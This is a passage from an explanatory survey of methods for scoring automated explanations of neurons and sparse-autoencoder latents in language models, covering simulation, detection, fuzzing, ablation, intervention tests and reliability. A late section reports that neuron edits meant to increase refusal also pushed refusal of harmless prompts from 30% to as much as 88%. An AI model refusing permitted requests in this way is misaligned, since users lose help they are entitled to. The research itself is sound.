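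| Predicted activation | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| True, minus its mean of 2 | −2 | 6 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Predicted, minus its mean of 2 | −2 | 4 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Product of the last two rows | 4 | 24 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 | −4 |

The products add up to 52. The squares of the third row add up to 72 and those of the fourth to 56, so the score is 52 / √(72 × 56), or 0.82. Most of the score comes from "court" and "tenant", where the simulator correctly predicted strong activity, and some comes from the four words where it correctly predicted none. Its prediction for "rent" lowered the score.

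Correlation ignores scale, so a simulator whose predictions were all half as large would also score 0.82. Squaring the score gives the share of the variation in the neuron's activity that the predictions can account for, which is about two-thirds here. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% and a score of 0.15 to about 2%.

### Top excerpts and random excerpts

The score depends heavily on which excerpts the test uses. Suppose the explainer had written "nouns" instead of "legal terms", and the simulator predicted 5 for "court", "tenant" and "rent" and 0 for everything else. This description would score 0.69 on the same sentence, although it is far too broad.

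A second sentence, "My sister put the cat in a box", shows the problem. The neuron is silent throughout. With "legal terms", the simulator predicts 0 for every word, and with "nouns" it predicts 5 for "sister", "cat" and "box". The score can be computed over the first sentence, over both sentences together, or over the second alone:

| Description | Court sentence | Both sentences | Cat sentence |
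|---|---|---|---|
| Legal terms | 0.82 | 0.85 | Undefined |
| Nouns | 0.69 | 0.44 | Undefined |

Adding a text on which the neuron does not activate separates the two descriptions much more clearly. That text cannot be scored by itself, because correlation is undefined when the neuron's activation never changes. Random-only scoring, which draws all its excerpts at random, can run into this problem. Its excerpts most closely resemble ordinary text, but neurons activate rarely, so a small sample may contain almost none of the activity that the description is supposed to predict.

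Bills and colleagues also reported top-and-random scores, which are calculated from both excerpts that activate the neuron strongly and random ones. One reason for using these scores, according to Atkinson and Feucht, is that a polysemantic neuron may have no short description that fits all its activity, but researchers can still use them to check whether the method would work if polysemanticity were solved. A high top-and-random score mainly indicates that the description fits the neuron's strongest responses.

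*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that the GPT-4 scores used five top excerpts and five random ones. At 64 tokens each, the five random excerpts total only 320 tokens. A description that wrongly predicted activity on one token in every thousand would, on average, make about one mistake in every three random samples of this size.

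In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI gave the example of a latent that is active on "stop" only when it follows "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a simulator that uses it can still achieve a high correlation. This is because random excerpts rarely contain the word, so they rarely include a "stop" on which the latent is inactive.

### The scores of GPT-2 XL

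Just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and the average was about 0.15. Scores were lower in later layers. OpenAI wrote that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting" and that GPT-4 had failed to understand many interesting ones.

A score may be low because no short sentence can capture what the neuron does, because the explainer missed a simple pattern, or because the simulator misapplied a good description. Bills and colleagues compared GPT-4's descriptions with descriptions by people to see how much the explainer contributed to low scores. The human descriptions scored higher, but *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports that their scores were still low, so a better explainer could have closed only part of the gap to a perfect score.

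People can also rate a description highly when it predicts a neuron's activations poorly. Five members of Lee and colleagues' team rated descriptions from 1 to 5 for neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, without knowing which method had produced each one. The descriptions GPT-4 wrote with the original layout averaged 4.4. On a similar sample of neurons, descriptions made in the same way had an average simulation score of 0.23, though the simulator was weaker than OpenAI's, which probably lowered the scores. The raters had also seen the neurons' activations in OpenAI's viewer, which made it easy to like descriptions that fit the passages shown there.

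OpenAI tried several ways to raise the scores. In one, GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its description, the researchers ran them through GPT-2, and GPT-4 revised the description based on the activations. For the neuron in the example above, GPT-4 might generate a sentence about a tennis court. If the neuron did not activate, GPT-4 could change "courts" to "courts of law". Revision improved scores, and so did using larger explainer models and subject models with different activation functions.

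In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025), Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi later developed the idea for latents, whose descriptions also tend to be too broad. They look for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the latent, rather than relying on a model to invent counterexamples. In EleutherAI's example, "stop the car" would be such a near miss, and it tests the explanation "the word 'stop'" far better than a random sentence would.

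Bills and colleagues made a more radical change by explaining directions in a layer instead of single neurons. They started from a random direction, described it, and adjusted it so that its activations matched the simulator's predictions more closely, then repeated the last two steps many times. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions in layer 10 had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This supports the view that describable concepts lie along directions that span multiple neurons. But the evidence is weaker than it appears from the gap in scores, because the procedure selected directions for high scores and did not select neurons that way.

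A bug discovered in August 2023 affects how far anyone can reuse these figures. According to the documentation of OpenAI's code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the researchers had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different activation function from the original. In GPT-2 Small, this changed the activations by 0.009 at the median and 0.17 at the 99.9th percentile. For a neuron with a maximum activation of 4, one step on the 0-to-10 scale is 0.4, so the error would rarely move a value by more than one step. It would matter more for a neuron whose activations are all small.

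The other correction is directly relevant to Kran's proposal. When OpenAI released descriptions for GPT-2 Small in July 2023, it warned that the method differed slightly from the one for GPT-2 XL and that the results "aren't directly comparable". DeepDecipher had GPT-4 scores for only these two models, so at that point its scores were not a proper basis for ranking any two models.

The method is still in use. Neuronpedia, a website where users can browse neurons and latents, offers a modified version with newer explainers such as GPT-4o on its *oai_token-act-pair* page.

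### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of time and compute, and for many units most of the numbers are zero. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues argue in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that a good description should above all separate texts that activate a latent from texts that don't. Latents are active so rarely that a yes-or-no prediction captures most of the variation in their activity. In the court sentence, for example, a prediction of 5 on "court", "tenant" and "owes" and 0 elsewhere scores 0.86, higher than the graded predictions, because it is right about whether the neuron is active on every word.

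They replaced simulation with two simpler tasks. In detection, the scorer reads the description and several short texts and decides which texts activate the latent. In fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the ones that activate it. The paper illustrates both with a latent that the explainer had described as "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". In these items, bold type stands for the marks:

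| Test | Text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski had his boss | Yes |
| Detection | names of months used in The Lord of the Rings | No |
| Fuzzing | Patriots **tight end** Rob Gronkowski had his boss | Yes |
| Fuzzing | You should know this **about** offensive line coaches | No |

Detection and fuzzing expose different mistakes. The description "texts about American football" would do well in detection, where the scorer doesn't have to identify a token, but would help little in fuzzing. The description "the word 'stop'" would do well in fuzzing, because the scorer could recognise the correctly marked tokens without knowing what must come before them. Detection could reveal that the description omits this context, but only if the test included some texts where "stop" appears without it.

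Paulo and colleagues estimated what it would cost to score 100,000 latents on 100 texts each, with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, as the scorer:

| Test | Cost |
|---|---|
| Detection | $588 |
| Fuzzing | $676 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 |

The new tests are at least five times cheaper than the fastest form of simulation and roughly 30 times cheaper than the slow form. Only the slow form works with models whose owners withhold the probabilities. EleutherAI had previously put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 at about $1,300 with Llama, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods.

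The saving does not seem to reduce accuracy much. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted a total of 700 texts, then compared how these ratings and each test ranked the latents. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. Fuzzing reached 0.69, simulation 0.60 and detection 0.59. Two even cheaper tests did much worse. One measured whether the description helped a language model predict the text, and reached 0.34. The other compared numerical representations of the description and the text, and reached 0.32.

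Fuzzing had looked less reliable in EleutherAI's earlier experiments, where the scorer generally accepted correctly marked texts but failed to reject wrongly marked ones. Each latent's test had 50 texts with correct marks and 20 with wrong ones, so a scorer that always answered yes would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, which would give such a scorer 50%. Fuzzing was still a poor check for descriptions that are too broad, because the scorer failed to reject wrong marks.

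The choice of test texts also affects detection. Zhang and Wang describe a latent that responds to mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. If the test used 100 random texts of 32 tokens each, there would be about a 73% chance that the latent was inactive in all of them, and any description that predicted no activity would then look perfect.

Paulo and colleagues avoid this by using 100 texts that activate the latent and 100 that don't. They take ten activating texts from each tenth of the latent's activation range, so the test also covers weak responses. But activating texts are far more common in this balanced test than in ordinary use. If a scorer using a description accepts 95% of activating texts and 5% of others, its balanced accuracy is 95%. Yet if the latent is active in one text in 1,000, fewer than 2% of the texts the scorer would accept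 in ordinary use activate it, the same problem that AlexNet's butterfly unit had.

Paulo and colleagues also tested descriptions across the whole activation range and found that those written from a unit's top excerpts were concise and specific but fitted the weaker activations badly. Descriptions written from a broader sample fitted more of the range but were sometimes too vague. A test that used only top excerpts would not have shown this difference. In the same study, latents scored much higher than neurons, even when the researchers counted only the most active neurons on each token.

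### Purity and other separate qualities

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) grades a description on four separate qualities, because a single score does not show in what way the description is wrong. Clarity is high if texts that a language model writes to fit the description activate the unit more than other texts do. Responsiveness is high if existing texts that express the described concept activate the unit more strongly than existing texts that don't. Purity is high if only texts that express the concept activate the unit strongly. Faithfulness concerns how changing the unit's activation affects the output of the model that contains the unit.

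The invented legal neuron from the previous section shows why the first three can differ. Its strongest responses are pure, but its responsiveness is poor because most legal texts don't activate it. Its clarity would depend on which legal texts the language model wrote. If the neuron really responds to "terms and conditions", contracts written by the model would activate it, but court rulings would not.

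EleutherAI had already tried a test much like clarity. A model wrote ten texts to fit each of about 300 descriptions of GPT-2 latents, and the researchers counted how many of the texts activated the latent. For a significant share of the descriptions, none of the ten did. The descriptions may have left out necessary context, or the model may have written poor examples, and this test cannot distinguish between the two.

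Most evaluations summarise the scores of thousands of units by averaging them. Zhang and Wang object that a few latents account for much more of the activity than others. They define a latent's dominance on a token as its activation divided by the sum of all the latents' activations. In the SAEs they evaluated, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active latents accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation. The most dominant latents were also systematically harder to interpret, so a simple average overstates how easy they are to understand.

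### Explainers built for the job

Bills and colleagues instructed a general-purpose model to explain neurons, while Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, trained models specifically for the task. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. This model is much closer than GPT-2 to the systems that safety benchmarks test.

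Neurons in this model can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, so each neuron gets two descriptions, one for each sign. For one neuron, the most negative activations occurred on texts about places in the American Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and the most positive on phrases such as "eastern Sierra" and "east coast". A description based only on the highest activations would have missed the texts about the Northwest.

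The main change was to write many descriptions and keep the best. For one neuron, five attempts scored 0.86, 0.28, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01. The neuron's top excerpts included an English notice about shares and texts in Russian and Italian, which suggested very different themes. The best description listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the one that scored 0.08 was about stability and reliability. If the explainer had written only one description, the neuron could have looked either easy or impossible to explain.

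Choi and colleagues trained the explainer on the best of 50 attempted explanations for each of 2,000 neurons. For the published database, the explainer wrote 25 candidates per description. Scoring them all with a large prompted simulator would have been too slow, so they also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the activations directly. This second model scored each candidate on 20 top excerpts and five random ones. The whole project cost about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron.

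They then compared the results with a human expert's descriptions of 100 neurons. On excerpts not used to choose the descriptions, the automatic ones averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. An ordinary prompted simulator, which had no training on similar descriptions, gave lower scores of 0.38 and 0.34 respectively. The comparison favoured the program, since it chose among 25 attempts per neuron and the expert wrote about three. Still, it shows that a small specialised explainer can match a person who spends a few minutes on each neuron, at least by this measure.

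The average scores of 0.61 for Llama's neurons and 0.15 for GPT-2 XL's aren't directly comparable, because the two projects used different texts, different mixes of top and random excerpts, different simulators and different numbers of attempts. The two averages from Transluce's simulators show how much the choice of simulator can matter. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator may learn links between descriptions and activations that make no sense to people. It could then give high scores to descriptions that are less useful to a human reader.

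Their database also contained "bible" neurons that were active on texts with no connection to the Bible. Superposition is a likely reason, and one sentence cannot fully describe such a neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) writes several descriptions for a polysemantic neuron instead of looking for a common theme. A neuron that responds to tax law and to football would get one description for each. This is more accurate than a vague phrase that covers both, but it makes scores harder to compare, because a long enough list of descriptions could predict almost any neuron's activity without making the neuron much easier to understand.

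All these explainers work from text and activations, as an outside observer would. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could learn to describe its own units. They trained the model on descriptions from existing methods, then tested it on units it had not been trained to describe. A model generally learned to describe itself better than another model could, even a more capable one. This suggests that a model can make some use of its access to its own internals. But the model can also learn the existing methods' mistakes, such as a preference for descriptions that fit only the strongest activations.

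### Scoring without a description

In every method described so far, a low score may be due to the unit, the explainer or the scorer. This is tolerable when the goal is to find the best available description of a unit, but it is a serious problem when comparing how easy two sets of units are to understand, because changing the explainer or prompt can change the scores even if the units stay the same.

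Paulo and Belrose, in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (ICLR 2026), remove the description for this reason. In one of their tests, the scorer sees several texts that activate a latent and has to find the one intruder that doesn't. The task is easy if the activating texts clearly belong together, but hard if the latent responds to unrelated things, because the texts then share no pattern that would set the intruder apart.

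The test resembles the one Zimmermann and colleagues used for image networks, but with a language model instead of a human participant. It eliminates errors from the explainer but not from the scorer, and the result still depends on which texts the researchers choose. As in the image version, a latent can score well without anyone learning what it represents.

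## Does a neuron that scores well matter to what the model does?

Apart from FADE's faithfulness measure, the scores described so far compare a description with a unit's activations. A unit's effect on the model's output depends on other weights, which for an MLP neuron are in the layer's second matrix. If those weights were zero, the neuron could respond perfectly to legal language without affecting the text the model writes. Later layers might also cancel what the neuron adds. Researchers therefore have to change the neuron and observe the output to find out what effect it has.

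### Removing selective units

The simplest such experiment is ablation, which usually means setting a unit's activation to zero and measuring how much worse the network performs. Morcos and colleagues used it in 2018 to check whether units with a high class selectivity index matter more than others. They ablated units one at a time in three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They compared each unit's selectivity with how much removing it worsened performance on test images.

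A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much damage ablating it would do. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, and ablating many highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Mutual information gave similar results.

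Ablating one unit at a time can mislead when a network has redundant neurons. Suppose two neurons both respond to Monarch butterflies, and the network needs only one of them to recognise the species. Removing either one changes nothing, so an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use butterfly neurons. Leavitt and Morcos raise this problem in *Selectivity considered harmful* and cite several studies with conflicting results. Amjad and colleagues confirmed the earlier findings for single units but found signs that selectivity helps when many units are removed together. Zhou and colleagues found that ablating a selective unit reduced accuracy for some classes and raised it for others, often leaving overall accuracy unchanged. A measure of overall performance can therefore hide a change in a specific behaviour that may matter for safety.

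Ablation can also be used to score a whole network. Morcos and colleagues trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks with various settings and measured each network's accuracy as they removed more and more of its units. Networks that kept more of their accuracy were also more accurate on new images, with a rank correlation of 0.914. This is a much closer link to behaviour than anything they found for selectivity, although the behaviour is ordinary accuracy on one simple dataset.

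### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problem of spares by changing selectivity during training. Training normally minimises a network's classification error. They added a second term,

loss = classification error − *α* × mean selectivity

so that a negative *α* trains the network to have less selective units and a positive *α* more selective ones. They trained 20 networks for each setting, and the main results for reduced selectivity were:

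| Network and images | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 20 | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 10 | Fell by about 1% |

Raising selectivity lowered ResNet18's accuracy even at the smallest positive *α* tested, and accuracy dropped to about 25% at *α* = 5.

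Training could in principle move a network's selectivity from single units to mixtures of units, which the added term does not measure. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each network for the mixtures with the highest selectivity. In networks trained with a negative *α*, these mixtures were also less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed. So the training seems to have reduced selectivity in most of the network instead of moving it into mixtures.

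They conclude that selective units are neither necessary nor sufficient for good accuracy. This is stronger evidence than ablation provides, because each network could adapt to the constraint from the start. But it covers only image classifiers, and it does not show that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) nevertheless suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may be "a red herring" for understanding how a network functions.

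*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity matters for learning during the first passes through the training data, even if the finished network can do without it. In a follow-up described in the same paper, Leavitt and Morcos found that networks trained to be more selective resisted adversarial attacks better, while those trained to be less selective coped better with natural disturbances to the images. Both kinds of robustness could count towards safety, so it's unclear whether a safety benchmark should reward high or low selectivity.

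### Two tests of GPT-4's descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues asked the corresponding questions about written descriptions. They randomly sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons from those whose GPT-4 descriptions had scored at least 0.8. (They count about 1,700 such neurons, whereas OpenAI announced just over 1,000.) If explanation scores are a good guide, these should be among the best-understood neurons in the model.

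Their observational test treats a description as the strict claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on all texts that mention the concept and on no others. To look for misses, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence around each. To look for false alarms, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fitted the description. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

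The neurons were active on 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the examples that activated them fitted the descriptions. The paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall, as Oikarinen and colleagues do. The F1 score, which combines the two and is high only if both are high, was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so GPT-4's descriptions do contain information about the neurons. But among these 300 neurons, a higher explanation score did not go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). That correlation is weak evidence about explanation scores in general, since all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1.

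GPT-4 described one neuron as "days of the week". The neuron was active for "Wednesday" in one sentence but not for "Thursday" at the start of another. It was also consistently active for "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on", and the days for which it was inactive did not come after "on". The neuron therefore seems to respond partly to a grammatical pattern, as in "on Monday" or "on Facebook", and GPT-4's description covered only the most common use of that pattern.

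Another neuron, supposedly for "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was about as active when the researchers replaced each adjective with its opposite. For example, it responded similarly to a "drastic" impact and a "negligible" one. The researchers inspected 100 descriptions with false alarms, and at least six had this problem with opposites. In most of the others, the neuron was also active on a second, unrelated group of words, as superposition would predict.

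This test is harsh in that it counts any activation above zero, whereas GPT-4 wrote its descriptions from the neuron's strongest activations. A description could therefore be accurate for strong activations and still do badly on the test. But anyone who relied on the description to know when the neuron was active would be wrong about half the time.

The intervention test concerns what the model does with the neuron. Huang and colleagues explain it with a neuron whose description is "years" and the prompt "The year after Y is", which the model should complete with the following year:

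1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Read the model's answer.

If the neuron carries the year the model uses for its answer, the model should now answer 2001. If the model still answers 2024, the neuron may well respond to years, but the answer does not depend on it in the way the description suggests.

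Huang and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, and tested 256 pairs of prompts for each task. Because a concept may be spread over many neurons, they also changed groups of neurons at once. They selected each group by GPT-4's explanation scores for the concept, by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the relevant words in the test prompts, or at random. They then measured the share of pairs in which the model's answer changed as expected.

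On most tasks, neurons chosen by explanation score did no better than random ones. Neurons chosen using descriptions about numbers did better than random, but far worse than neurons chosen from activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

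The failure of single neurons is only weak evidence against the descriptions, because a neuron can contribute to a concept without controlling it. The comparison with random groups is stronger evidence, since both groups had the same number of neurons. The third method had an advantage because it used the words in the test prompts. But its success means that neurons with the right effects existed and that their activations could help to find them, while GPT-4's descriptions and scores mostly did not help.

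### Describing what a unit does to the output

One response to these results is to describe a unit's effects directly. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo and colleagues give the example of a latent in Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open-weight models. Activating it makes the model write words about reputation, but the texts on which it is normally active have no simple theme. It tends to be active where a word about reputation is likely to come next. To explain the latent from those texts, an explainer would have to work out much of what the model computes before reaching it, whereas to describe its effects, the explainer only has to notice which words appear when it is activated.

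Their intervention score measures whether a description fits such an effect. The subject model continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the latent's activation changed. A scorer then reads each continuation and estimates how probable the description is:

score = average log *p*(description | changed text) − average log *p*(description | normal text)

For example, if the scorer gives "words about reputation" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after normal text and 1 in 100 after changed text, the score is log 10, or about 2.3. If the change made no visible difference, the score would be about 0.

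A very strong intervention can make the scorer's task too easy. If the intervention forced the model to write "reputation" repeatedly, any scorer would identify the theme, whatever the latent does in normal use. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by how much they change the model's probabilities for the next token.

In the one layer tested, latents from a trained SAE scored higher than latents from an untrained one, and real descriptions scored higher than randomly assigned ones. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Fuzzing used a description of each latent's inputs, while intervention scoring used a separate description of its effects, so latents whose inputs are easy to describe are, if anything, slightly less likely to have effects that are easy to describe. Ranking latents by fuzzing score would put some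 of those with the clearest influence on the output near the bottom.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) proposes two more ways to describe a unit from its effects on the model's output, and tests every description against both inputs and outputs. Combining these descriptions with the usual ones, which are based on top passages, gave the best results on both tests. The output-based descriptions were often more abstract versions of the input-based ones, and sometimes the two together suggested a meaning that neither had alone. These results support reporting both descriptions for each unit, since a single explanation score, however accurate, covers either the unit's inputs or its effects on outputs, and a reader would want to know both.

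### Adding causal impact to a composite score

Another response is to keep selectivity and average it with other measures. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis, does this with InterpScore, which gives equal weight to four numbers between 0 and 1:

- Selectivity is based on the gap between the neuron's mean activations on images with and without a concept, in standard deviations.
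- Causal impact is based on how much the model's output vector changes, relative to its length, when the neuron's activation is set to zero or doubled.
- Robustness measures how little the neuron's activation changes when the images contain noise, shuffled pieces or small adversarial changes.
- Human recognition is the share of images, among those chosen for the neuron, in which people recognise the concept.

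Bocini tested ten neurons in one layer of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Four of them show the range of results:

| Neuron | Selectivity | Causal impact | Robustness | Human recognition | InterpScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 | 0.616 |
| Sailboat | 1.000 | 0.136 | 0.161 | 0.834 | 0.533 |
| Fashion model | 1.000 | 0.310 | 0.067 | 0.440 | 0.454 |
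| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.204 | 0.361 |

Selectivity could not separate these ten neurons because its standard deviation across them was only about 0.0002, compared with 0.07 for InterpScore. This is partly because Bocini had picked neurons with high selectivity, but researchers often select neurons for close study in the same way. Among neurons chosen this way, selectivity provides no further information about which ones affect the output.

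Most of the spread in InterpScore comes from human recognition, which varies far more than the other components. If the neurons had differed only in causal impact, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 0.02. InterpScore also averages causal impact with robustness, even though neurons with more impact tended to be less robust (a rank correlation of −0.76). The fashion-model neuron has the most impact of the ten and nearly the least robustness, but its middling total doesn't show either.

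Bocini also reports that the average of the first three parts predicts human recognition better than selectivity does, but with only ten neurons, the rank correlation of 0.33 could easily be chance (*p* = 0.35). The causal measure captures only the size of a change. The sailboat neuron's score of 0.136 corresponds to a shift of about 15% in the output vector, which may have nothing to do with boats.

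### Choosing neurons by their effect on refusal

Safety researchers ask more specifically which neurons influence whether a model refuses a harmful request. *Finding Safety Neurons* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to answer this. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier paper compared activations and then intervened on about 5% of neurons, which restored most safety behaviour. It also cites work that traces refusal to a single direction, to several independent directions, and to one MLP neuron that is sufficient by itself.

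Their own study compares seven ways of choosing the neurons, each of which ranks them by importance. It uses "neuron" more broadly, to mean one row of any weight matrix in the model's attention or MLP layers, and removes a neuron by setting its row to zero. Four of the rankings are simple baselines: random order, the size of the weights, the row's mean activation, and Wanda, which combines weights with the size of the inputs. Two use attribution methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and integrated gradients (IG), which trace an output back through the network to estimate how much each row contributed. The last merges the two attribution rankings.

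The first test used five base models, with between 1 and 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. If a ranking is right, removing the 30% of rows it puts last should do little harm and removing the top 30% should do a great deal. Perplexity measures the harm, and a higher value means that the model predicts text less well. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, along with how closely each ranking from eight sample texts matched the ranking from 128:

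| Ranking | Agreement between 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity without the bottom 30% | Perplexity without the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| IG | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| LRP and IG merged | 0.945 | 66 | 1,540,000 |

Mean activation and Wanda each gave almost the same ranking every time, but removing the rows they ranked as unimportant made the model useless. A per-neuron number can be highly repeatable and still fail to identify which neurons matter. Even removing rows by the merged ranking did considerable damage, leaving average accuracy on eight standard tasks at 0.39, where guessing gives about 0.28.

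The second test used chat versions of the three Llama models and of Qwen3-8B. Eswar and colleagues used 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to measure whether the model's next token was more likely to begin a refusal ("Unfortunately") or an agreement ("Sure"). They then used the attribution methods to estimate which rows pushed towards agreement more strongly on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. They lowered the scores of rows that the model needs for ordinary text, and set the rows that still scored highest to zero.

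In Llama-3.1-8B, this edit raised refusals of hate and crime prompts to between 82% and 95%. The unedited model had refused 49% of hate prompts. The edited model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts, and its perplexity rose by only 2 to 4 points. Choosing rows by mean activation instead made the model less safe, cutting refusals of hate prompts to 12%.

To check that the particular rows mattered, they removed the same number of rows from each layer at random and compared refusal rates with those for rows chosen by LRP:

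| Topic of the harmful prompts | Rows chosen by LRP | Random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56% | 0.5% |

This is good evidence that the chosen rows affect refusal, but a model that refuses more is not necessarily safer. On a harder set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edits for hate and crime lowered scores on school mathematics problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. The medical and legal edits removed about 10% of all rows and left the model unable to solve any of these problems. The reported rates are also the best of 36 settings for each case, and neighbouring settings were often 10 to 20 points lower.

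LRP and IG shared only 3% to 6% of their top-ranked rows, yet both sets produced refusal. Which method worked better varied with the model and the topic. Eswar and colleagues take the small overlap as a sign that many different sets of rows can produce the same behaviour, and they claim only that their rows are sufficient for refusal, not necessary. A list of a model's "refusal neurons" therefore depends heavily on the method used, and two models with very different lists could refuse the same requests.

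## How much of a score comes from the test and not from the neuron?

Eswar and colleagues looked for refusal neurons with two attribution methods, and the two lists barely overlapped. Explanation scores also depend on the method. A team computing one has to choose the texts, the explainer, the scorer and the layout of the test items, and each choice can change the score even when the unit and its activations stay the same. If these choices affect scores more than the units do, a gap between two published scores may come entirely from how the two teams ran their tests.

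A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result even when details that should not matter change. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too much is reliable but not valid. A scale whose reading jumps by 20 kilograms within a minute can't be a valid measure of weight, so it makes sense to check reliability first.

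### Reliability as a number

Statisticians often express reliability as the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between units / (variance between units + variance within units)

The variance between units reflects how much scores differ from one unit to another, and the variance within units reflects how much one unit's score differs across repeats of the test. The ICC is 1 if each unit's score is the same in every run. If the ICC is near 0, a unit's score in one run does not help predict its score in the next.

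Suppose a researcher scores four latents on one sample of texts and then on a second sample. The table shows two ways the second test could turn out:

| Latent | First sample | Second sample, case 1 | Second sample, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ICC with the first sample | | 0.92 | 0.14 |

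The average is 0.5 in every column, so averages alone can't show that the test is less repeatable in case 2, where latent D moves from last place to joint first. Estimates of the ICC can also fall below zero, which happens when scores for the same unit vary more than the differences between units would lead one to expect.

### Changing one part of the test at a time

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured the ICC of four explanation scores for latents: simulation (predicting activation values), detection (picking out the activating texts), fuzzing (judging marked tokens) and a version of FADE's purity. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and aimed for about 250 active latents in each experiment.

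They changed one part of the procedure at a time. For the corpus, they used the Pile, which is a mixed collection of text, a cleaned web collection called C4, Wikipedia, and computer code from GitHub. For the sample, they drew ten texts at random from each latent's 100 most activating ones, and did this five times. They used two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and also had a model reword each description three times without changing its meaning. Gemini Flash was always the scorer. In each cell of the table, the ICC for Pythia comes first and the one for Apertus second:

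| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
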